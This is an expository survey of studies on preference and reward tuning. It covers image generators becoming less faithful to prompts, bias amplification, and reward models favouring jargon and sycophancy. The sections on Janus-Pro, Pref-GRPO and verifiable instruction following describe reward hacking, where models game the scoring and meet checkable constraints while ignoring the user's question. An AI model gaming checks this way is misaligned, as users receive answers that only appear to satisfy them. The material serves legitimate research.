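Ten generators received the same 300 pairs of prompts. The table shows average HPSv3 scores against the original caption, which measure conventional quality. A generator that follows the rewritten prompts should score much lower on them than on the original prompts.

| Generator | Further tuning or origin | Plain image | Unattractive image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
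| Flux Dev | base for the next two | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | a prompt-following benchmark | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | one company's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SDXL | base | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | general aesthetics | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | base for the next two | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| SD3.5-GenEval | a prompt-following benchmark | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
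| SD3.5-PickScore | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | closed model | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is the clearest case of harm. Its developers tuned Flux Dev on HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for matching the prompt. Its unattractive images scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary ones. On about 64% of the prompts, the judge found that DanceFlux's image from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its plain image did. The CLIP score evidently didn't keep DanceFlux faithful to the prompt, although CLIP-L scored the better-fitting image higher in most pairs. The appeal reward may have had too much weight in the mixture.

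DanceFlux also had trouble showing negative emotions. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and had BLIP rate how clearly the face showed it. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four.

Playground's results are harder to interpret. Its images score nearly three points higher than SDXL's whether or not the prompt asks for faults, so asking for faults lowers both generators' scores by about the same amount. By that measure, Playground responds to the request as strongly as SDXL does. But the judge preferred the unattractive image to the plain one significantly less often for Playground than for SDXL (p < 0.00001).

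Tuning SD3.5 on PickScore produced the reverse combination. The unattractive images became much more conventional, with their score rising from 6.5 to 10.7, but the success rate did not fall significantly (p = 0.57). An image counts as a success if it has even a slight advantage over the plain image, so a generator can pass by adding a little blur where the user asked for a lot. These results suggest that the PickScore version still responds to such requests, but more weakly. They don't support the stronger claim that preference tuning makes a generator ignore them.

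Tuning SD3.5 to follow prompts, using the GenEval benchmark, left its scores on requests for unattractive pictures almost unchanged. GenEval tests skills such as counting and positioning objects, and a generator can evidently improve at these without getting better at making a scene look bleak.

Flux Krea did best in its family even though its developers also tuned it on preferences. They tuned it toward their own taste, in part to avoid a typical AI look, and started from a rawer version of Flux than Flux Dev. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The conference slides compare Krea with DanceFlux on prompts for political images, such as a kneeling soldier beneath a sky of blood. The slides describe DanceFlux's versions as polished and Krea's as keeping the critique. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's image higher in all 20 pairs.

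Nano Banana shows that a generator can make attractive pictures and still follow requests for unattractive ones. Its plain images score about as well as Flux Dev's, and its unattractive images score lower than those of any other generator in the test. The comparison can't explain how Nano Banana achieves this, because Google hasn't disclosed enough about the model.

### Majority taste as a default

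One objection is that most people prefer attractive pictures, so a developer has good practical reason to build a generator that produces them. The objection also holds that many of the requested qualities are technical flaws, so failing to reproduce them is no great loss. Guo and colleagues reply that mood, realism and brightness are matters of style. Of their dimensions, they say, only poor clarity might count as a flaw, and photographers use even blur on purpose to convey motion or emotion.

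Their main reply is about control. They compare image generators to Photoshop, which people expect to carry out their intentions, but accept that a system may follow general taste until the user asks for something else. This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Majority taste is a sensible guide to what a user wants when the prompt leaves the matter open, but not when the user has just asked for murky light and clashing colours. The example of Nano Banana suggests that a model can follow such requests without making its default images worse for everyone else.

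The researchers also warn of "reversed alignment", in which users who keep receiving polished pictures learn to want them. They borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number, such as a step count, displaces the richer value it stood for. Both are possible, but the experiments measured models, not users, so they provide no evidence that anyone's taste has changed. They also do not show how often people request unattractive pictures, because a language model wrote the prompts from a list of faults. If such requests are rare, few users lose much, but the loss to an artist who needs a bleak picture is the same. The slides recommend letting users set how strongly general preferences apply, recruiting more varied raters and disclosing what the tuning optimises.

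Defaults can also do harm when a prompt doesn't specify how a person should look. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a reward. They started with images of people of various apparent races and prompts that named only an occupation, such as a doctor at a hospital. Optimising for HPS made 89.2% of the people who hadn't looked White look White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. CLIP wasn't trained on preference votes, so votes can't be the only source of the shift.

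Another set of prompts specified the person's gender and an everyday activity, such as holding a phone. None called for sexual content, but optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Both results depend on automatic classifiers, and Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test generators tuned on these rewards.

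Generators can show similar tendencies without such optimisation. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated 5,984 images of people with two openly released models and had social media users rate 1,200 of them. They report that 86.5% of images showed lighter skin tones, and that prompts mentioning supposedly ugly traits, such as a wide nose, consistently produced more sexualised pictures.

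## How training on a preference reward enlarges its bias

A slight bias in a reward model can become a strong one in the generator tuned on it. In the earlier example, the prettier image A missed a requirement but won 62% of votes against image B, which met every requirement. Suppose a base model produces images like A and images like B equally often. If the penalty for moving away from the base model has a weight of 1, ideal tuning makes 62% of the images resemble A, matching the vote. If the weight is 0.2, 92% resemble A and only 8% resemble B, even though B won 38% of the votes.

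### How tuning makes a trait more common

Shapira and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. They developed it to study sycophancy, but it applies to any trait that one can measure in an output, such as a missing object. In their notation, where a larger β means a stronger push towards reward, the ideal solution given earlier becomes

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

The factor e^(βr) is the output's weight. Z is the average weight of the base model's outputs for that prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Let g measure the trait, for example with 1 for an image that omits a requested object and 0 for one that includes it. After tuning, the average of g is E[g · e^(βr)] / Z, where the expectation runs over the base model's outputs. Subtracting the base model's own average leaves

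E_tuned[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The trait becomes more common when the covariance is positive, meaning that outputs with the trait tend to have above-average weights, and rarer when it is negative. This is true whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. For example, omissions can spread because images with fewer objects tend to be tidier, and tidy images score well.

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the formula becomes

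change in share = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of base outputs with and without the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are their mean weights. Suppose 30% of a base model's images omit a requested object, and these have a mean weight of 1.5, against 1.0 for the rest. Then Z = 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.15, and the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15 ≈ 0.09. The share of images that omit the object rises from 30% to 39%. If all images within each group have the same reward, doubling β squares the weights and the share reaches 49%. Doubling β again brings it to 68%.

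The product p₁ · p₀ is zero when the base model never shows the trait, so tuning can't amplify it, however much the reward would favour it. This holds only if the trait's probability is exactly zero. A trait found in one output in a thousand, with a lead of five points and β = 1, would rise to about 13%.

The formula compares mean weights, and the group with the higher mean reward can have the lower mean weight. Suppose images without the trait all score 0.5, while 90% of images with it score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. With β = 0.1, tuning makes the trait slightly rarer, as expected from the mean rewards. With β = 1, each image that scores 3 has a weight of about 20. This raises the mean weight of images with the trait to 2.9, against 1.6 for the others, so the trait becomes more common. Stronger optimization can therefore turn a slight decrease in a trait into an increase.

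Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, follows a similar rule:

E_best[g] − E_base[g] = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. With N = 16, an output at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely as before, while one at the median almost disappears. These changes depend only on how the outputs rank, not on the gaps between their scores.

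Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the result for tuning assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited votes and a generator that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops before that optimum. It also changes one network that serves every prompt, so a habit that earns reward on one prompt may spread to another where the base model didn't have it.

The theorem allows preference tuning to either increase or reduce faithfulness. If faithful images have higher weights on balance, tuning makes them more common. The direction depends on the reward and on what the base model produces, so finding it takes experiments.

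### Janus-Pro trained on different rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares rewards of different kinds on the same generator, Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images. The researchers trained copies of its one-billion-parameter version on one of three rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
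- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt

Each reward mainly improved scores of its own type. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but clearly lowered the object-detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM did the opposite. The HPS-trained model made vivid, oversaturated pictures and placed objects less accurately, while the other two models made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the researchers plotted only the first 1,200 for HPS because its scores collapsed soon afterwards.

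The artefacts mentioned earlier, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets, appeared in every run. To find out why the rewards had not prevented them, the team collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible artefacts and the other did not. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A reward that barely penalises artefacts does little to train a generator to avoid them. The covariance result implies that artefacts can then become more common if they tend to accompany something that raises the reward, such as strong colour.

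The benchmark results are less straightforward. WISE tests whether an image generator can apply general knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Janus-Pro version | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
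| 1B, after HPS training | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 7B, base | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, after HPS training | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

HPS training improved the smaller model's consistency slightly more than training with the object-detector reward, which reached 0.291. This is probably because a weak generator often fails to draw anything recognisable, so better-made pictures also match their prompts more often. The larger model had less to gain in this way. Its pictures became more attractive but less realistic and slightly less consistent. On a second benchmark, the smaller model's score for matching the prompt rose only from 0.506 to 0.507.

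### Preference-only training on newer generators

Two studies by researchers at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles tested preference rewards on stronger generators. Ban, Xie and colleagues (*Arena-T2I Hard*, June 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Arena users, with HPSv3 as the only reward. They measured faithfulness by splitting each prompt into yes/no questions and having a vision-language model answer them about the generated image.

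After 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33% on held-out prompts and faithfulness had fallen by about 14%, both relative to their starting values. Training FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps on PickScore alone cut faithfulness by only 1.1%.

The team also tested its tuned generators on 310 unusually demanding prompts, with about 30 questions per prompt. The table gives the share of questions the images passed.

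| Only reward | SD3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |

Four of the six tuned generators did better than their base models, although one gain was negligible. Training on HPSv3 again lowered SD3.5's faithfulness by 14% but raised FLUX.1's by 5%. Training on PickScore also raised FLUX.1's score, despite the slight loss on ordinary prompts. The two tests used different prompts and different models as judges, so a drop as small as 1.1% may not be real.

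In the October study, Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, which had the highest Arena score of any open image model at the time. The reward for each was either PickScore or their own reward model, fitted to Arena votes. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared images from the tuned and base models on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and GPT-5.4 repeated the comparison. A win rate of 0.5 means the tuned and base models did equally well.

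| Generator | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

For FLUX.2, the two judges disagreed about which reward had done more harm. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.507 result runs from 0.480 to 0.533, so the result is consistent with no overall change. Ideogram-4 clearly got worse with either reward. Its runs combined the preference reward with a reward for rendering requested text correctly, which the team had added after finding that tuning damaged the model's ability to write legible text.

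These figures may slightly overstate the tuned models' performance, because the team saved five versions from each FLUX.2 run and reported the one that did best on these same prompts. The team also ran each training recipe with only one random seed.

An overall win rate can hide a loss in faithfulness that is offset by a gain in appeal. Gemini also compared the outputs on each criterion. For FLUX.2, the win rates on faithfulness fell below one half with both rewards and kept falling as training continued. With the Arena reward, the tuned model still won at least half of the comparisons on aesthetics, so the overall result of 0.507 combines a loss in faithfulness with a gain in aesthetics. The pictures show the same pattern, with generic decoration added and some requested content missing.

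The preference-only generators were not entered in Arena, so these results don't show how people would have voted. The Arena reward models human votes, while the judge, Gemini, followed written criteria that list faithfulness first. Users might have rated the tuned images higher than Gemini did.

### Garbled text and photorealism

The October team examined 205 cases in which its best early version of FLUX.2 still failed after training, and found two recurring faults. Some images contained garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings of letters on a napkin. Others were cinematic and photorealistic when the prompt had asked for a different style, as with the Elsa Beskow illustration.

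This generator's reward combined a preference score with a score for including what the prompt requested and, for strict prompts, a score for leaving out what the user didn't want. Ban and colleagues attribute both faults to the preference score. They later retrained the generator so that an image with either fault could not receive a positive preference score.

Their explanation is plausible. Neither of the other scores rewards stray lettering, and both could penalise a photograph when the prompt asks for a storybook illustration. A preference score could outweigh that penalty if voters often like photographic detail. But the team reports no matching audit of generators trained without the preference score, so the audit shows which faults appeared, but their cause remains an inference.

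The same combination of rewards produced no clear faults of this kind in Ideogram-4. That generator is particularly good at rendering text, and it was also trained with the extra reward for legible text, so either could explain the difference.

### Why the size of the loss varies

Part of the variation comes from the reward. The cleanest comparison is in the June study, where SD3.5 Medium was trained separately on several rewards with the same settings. The PickScore version won 52.2% of overall comparisons against the base model, while the HPSv3 version won 32.9%. HPSv3 also did much worse than PickScore in Guo and colleagues' test of requests for unattractive pictures. The June study's ImageReward version won 32.8% of comparisons, but its faithfulness on the demanding prompts hadn't fallen, so a generator can apparently lose quality without following prompts less closely.

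Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that reward models which predict human preferences poorly are easier to exploit. They tested four reward models on two sets of human choices. CLIP matched the human choice in 60% of cases and HPS in 73%, while two newer models, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. ICT and one of the test sets come from the lead author's earlier work, so the results may favour ICT.

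Inaccurate reward models can't fully explain the damage, because Ban and colleagues describe HPSv3 as a stronger model of preferences than PickScore, and HPSv3 did far more damage to SD3.5. Weak predictors leave more errors for a generator to exploit, but if voters sometimes choose looks over faithfulness, a reward model that predicts their votes better will also reproduce that choice more reliably.

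The base model also matters because the covariance depends on the images it produces. In the demanding test, training on HPSv3 lowered faithfulness on SD3.5 and raised it on FLUX.1. This would happen if SD3.5's high-scoring images tended to miss more of the prompt while FLUX.1's tended to include more of it. The researchers did not measure these covariances, so this is only a possible explanation. Results from the two versions of Janus-Pro suggest that a base model's weaknesses also affect how much it can gain.

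Longer training usually increases the loss in the quality that the reward doesn't target. Ba and colleagues show this using CLIP as the only reward, with faithfulness as the target and appeal as the quality that suffered. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while two preference scores, which measure appeal, had barely moved. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The scores are on different scales, so the percentages don't show whether people would see the gain in faithfulness or the loss of appeal as larger.

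Training length can matter more than the penalty for moving away from the base model. The FLUX.1 runs in the June study had no such penalty, so a generator that fully maximized the reward would produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Training ended long before the generator reached that extreme, so stopping early limited its movement away from the base model, as a penalty would have. However, step counts aren't comparable between studies because the studies used different batch sizes and learning rates.

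Prompts also differ in how high their images can score. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score varied considerably between prompts. They argue that many training methods cause reward hacking by setting the same target score for every prompt. But the formula they criticise subtracts the reward from a constant target, and a constant doesn't change the direction or size of a training step, so it can't cause the problem on its own. Their stronger point is that training keeps optimising for a higher score after a prompt's images have become as good as they can be. From then on, the score can rise only through errors in the reward model.

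### Small differences in score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace reward hacking to a particular step in GRPO. After comparing an image's reward with its group's average, GRPO divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result is the "advantage", which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages that image:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / σ

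Four images that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 2.501, 2.502, 2.503 and 2.504 receive the same advantages, although their scores barely differ. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". In the covariance theorem, dividing by σ multiplies β by 1/σ, so training pushes hardest on the prompts where the reward model's scores differ least.

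Random errors in such small differences should largely cancel out over many groups, but a consistent error will not. If slightly more saturated images always score a thousandth of a point higher, training will keep pushing the model toward more saturated images.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images for each. With HPSv2 as the only reward, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality began to collapse at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores both quality and fit to the prompt, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. The generator and training method were the same in both cases, so the difference in style came from the reward.

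| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise comparison model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks test how well images follow their prompts. Training on HPSv2 lowered both scores, and the largest drop on UniGenBench was in following a requested style, which fell from 83.9 to 75.2. Three quality scores not used in training still rose slightly, so the model would have seemed to improve by most of the usual measures of appeal. Training on UnifiedReward raised both benchmark scores despite the dark drift, so it is another reward based partly on human preferences that made a generator more faithful.

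The last two rows test the team's remedy. In Pref-GRPO, a separate model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. To separate the effect of win rates from that of a better model, the researchers also calculated win rates from the ordinary UnifiedReward scores. This greatly reduced the dark drift, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor.

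Most of the gain on UniGenBench came from the comparison model. Switching UnifiedReward from scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and replacing UnifiedReward with the comparison model added another 5.1.

The control experiment also fits the proposed explanation less well than it first appears. In the example above, the four nearly identical images would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO normalises to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before. So when no scores are tied, win rates don't stop training from magnifying tiny differences. They do limit the influence of one unusually high score, which may be why the drift became weaker. If the fourth image had scored 2.600, its advantage would have been 1.73 under ordinary scoring but still 1.34 with win rates.

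Normalisation within a group also can't explain all the losses of faithfulness. The training method in the October study compares each image's score with those of other images for the same prompt, but divides the difference by the standard deviation across a batch of 1,152 images from 48 prompts. A prompt whose images all score nearly the same therefore has little influence on the update. FLUX.2 still became less faithful when trained on preferences alone.

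## Instruction following in preference-tuned language models

Preference tuning has made some image models less faithful to their prompts, and it could do the same to language models. Researchers have measured which features of an answer reward models favour, whether reward models detect when an answer breaks an instruction, and how well language models follow instructions after tuning. A reward model's faults don't always carry over to the language model tuned on it, so the language model's instruction following has to be measured directly.

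### Features that reward models favour

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers, but long answers also tend to contain more lists and more detail. To separate such features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to strengthen one feature, for example by turning a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes, so the model then rewrote the altered answer back into a plain one. The team compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have such side effects.

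Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote determined the human preference. Four open reward models disagreed with this preference on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, choosing the altered answer much more often than people did. For lists, they disagreed on only 12.6%, because people liked lists too.

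For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. The overall rates can still be similar because reward models and people may favour flattery in different conversations. Three chatbots used as judges showed a clearer bias, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

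The disagreement figures are probably somewhat too high, because the measure treats a tie declared by people as a vote against the altered answer. A reward model that slightly favoured the altered answer in a tied pair therefore counted as disagreeing with them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models, for the source of the bias. They sampled 2,500 pairs and examined those where only one answer had a given feature. The answer with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon 54.4%. They conclude that training turns small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

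That explanation fits jargon well, since the training data slightly favoured jargon and the reward models strongly favoured it. It fits the other features less well. The data favoured lists by a larger margin, but the reward models mostly agreed with people about them. Some of the worst disagreement between reward models and people was over vague answers, but the team doesn't report that the training data favoured those.

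Their remedy is to add training pairs that teach the reward model to reject answers with the unwanted feature. They take a pair in which neither answer has the feature and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Training on these pairs reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

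But the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured either feature more often than people did, so training against these features overcorrected. The remedy works only when a reward model overvalues a feature, so developers first have to compare the model's preferences with people's.

These tests concern how appealing an answer is, not whether it follows instructions. If a reward model scores a long answer to an ordinary question above a short one, that isn't an instruction-following error, because the user didn't ask for a short answer.

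### Broken instructions that judges miss

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether judges notice when an answer breaks an instruction. It has 842 instructions, each with a checklist averaging about five constraints, and 6,011 answers from 16 language models. Annotators marked each constraint as met or violated, except where a program could check it. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. This avoids having to decide whether, say, a wrong format is worse than a missing detail.

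The researchers also tried to keep differences in appeal from affecting the comparison. All the answers to an instruction came from the same language model, so their style was similar, and annotators removed pairs in which the less faithful answer was better written. A low score on this benchmark therefore suggests that a judge failed to detect violations, not that it detected them and chose the more attractive answer anyway.

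| Judge | Detecting violations (F1) | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | – | – | 0.133 |

The F1 score is high only if a judge finds most violations and raises few false alarms. The ranking columns show Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the correct one.

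Judges were much better at recognising constraints that an answer had met than those it had violated. For met constraints, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.909 and people had 0.923. But the answers met about three-quarters of all constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85. Detecting violations is therefore the more informative test, and even people found it difficult. Judges struggled most with constraints on style and social situation, and did better with numbers and formats.

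Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best of the eight dedicated reward models tested. Its τ of 0.133 would mean ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model receives no checklist, so it has to identify the constraints in the prompt, check each one and reduce the result to a single number. The chatbots also did worse without a checklist, but the best of them still scored far higher than the reward models.

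A correlation of 0.133 is weak but positive. By the covariance formula, tuning on such a reward could make answers slightly more faithful if nothing else affected the scores. In ordinary use, differences in length and tone could easily outweigh this weak signal, so the tuned models themselves need to be tested.

### What happens to tuned models

The usual test of instruction following is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with several preference methods. DPO raised its IFEval accuracy from 52.7% to 54.9%, and five other established methods raised it to between 53.5% and 54.3%. The team's own method, which trains only on answers that several AI evaluators agree are good or bad, raised it to 57.3%.

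The gain from DPO is about 12 prompts and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 7.41 to 7.08 out of 10. If preference tuning had traded instruction following for appeal, instruction following should have fallen and the MT-Bench score should have risen.

Tülu 3, an openly released language model, improved more. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eight-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on IFEval before DPO and 81.1 after. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares chat answers, rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) tested the same two checkpoints and found a similar IFEval gain, from 67.46 to 75.23. Two teams have measured the gain,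 but only for a single training run.

These results are evidence against the idea that preference tuning generally weakens instruction following. However, neither model was trained on holistic votes by human users. The preferences for Mistral came from UltraFeedback, in which AI models rate several aspects of each answer. Those for Tülu came from frontier models, which also wrote the answers. Training on a stronger model's answers may improve a weaker model's instruction following even if the judge chose those answers for some other reason. Tuning on holistic human votes, such as those from Arena, could have a different effect.

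A comparison by Pásztor and colleagues also seems to show a trade-off. They trained one Tülu model to act as both a Leader, which answers the prompt, and a Follower, which tries to improve that answer.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu before preference tuning | 8.83 | 14.26 | 67.46 |
| Tülu after DPO | 33.37 | 40.15 | 75.23 |
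| Leader | 35.04 | 25.59 | 71.71 |
| Follower | 44.57 | 34.47 | 61.92 |

In chat, the Follower's win rate is well above the DPO version's when adjusted for length but below it without the adjustment, so which one people would prefer depends on how one treats length. On IFEval, the Follower scores 13 points lower than the DPO version.

Preference training didn't cause the Follower's low IFEval score. Even before this training, the original Tülu model's score fell from 67.46 to 59.89 when the researchers asked it to improve an earlier answer. They suggest that the longer context may be responsible. Training then raised the Follower's score by two points. The Leader, which answers directly, improved on both tests.

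### Training on constraints that a program can check

A more direct way to improve instruction following is to reward it. Pyatkin and colleagues took existing instructions, added one or more verifiable constraints to each, and wrote a short program to check every type of constraint. The reward for an answer is

reward = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

where vᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ scale its contribution. If each constraint met is worth one point, an answer that meets four out of five earns four points. The team then trained the model with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt. Neither a person nor a reward model has to judge the answers.

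The team suspected that many models had learned the 25 types of constraint in IFEval without learning to follow constraints in general. They therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 other types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. They kept all 58 out of training. Training the DPO version of Tülu on verifiable constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gain shows that the skill carried over to unfamiliar constraints.

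A separate experiment compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. The DPO pairs came from the answers of five other language models, and each pair contained one answer that met every constraint and one that did not.

| Starting version of Tülu | Test | Trained with DPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Before preference tuning | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
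| After preference tuning | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| After preference tuning | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads by about nine or ten points on IFEval but by much less on IFBench, where a 1.3-point difference amounts to four prompts. Its advantage is therefore clear only for the types of constraint it was trained on.

The way DPO measures progress may partly explain the gap in the Tülu experiment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. If the rejected answer starts out 100 times as likely, reducing that to 10 times lowers the loss, because the loss depends on the change from the starting model. But the model will still usually break the constraint. GRPO scores the model's own answers, so it keeps penalising the violations the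 model commits. Nobody has tested this explanation.

DPO has a further disadvantage when prompts contain many constraints, because it needs at least one answer that meets them all, while GRPO can learn from answers that meet only some. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and 2% were for prompts with five.

### Answers that pass every check but ignore the question

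Rewarding only the constraints makes responses worse in other ways. The version of Tülu that reached 92.2 on IFEval won only 21.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, down from 33.5%. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. An over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

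Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that frontier models sometimes do the same. They gave models IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Three strong language models then rated how well each answer dealt with the request itself on a scale from 1 to 10.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it received only the request, and scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which met the constraint but scored 2.00. Among the frontier models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All of them answered well without the constraints, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

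The same pattern appeared in OLMo 3, an open family of models with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs compared, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained five setups of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) using either the constraint reward alone or their own remedy, CALIF. The table shows average IFBench scores.

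| Version | Constraint score (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

When the model was trained with the constraint reward alone, quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where it had failed the check before training and passed afterward. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the model had already been passing, so training had replaced some good answers that met the constraints with worse ones.

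Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judges rated each answer without considering the constraint. If every word in a summary must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best summary will read badly. But many of the failures were avoidable. One user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model's short explanation met the limit and scored 7. After training on constraints alone, the model answered only "config", which also met the limit but scored 1.

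### Putting the question back into the reward

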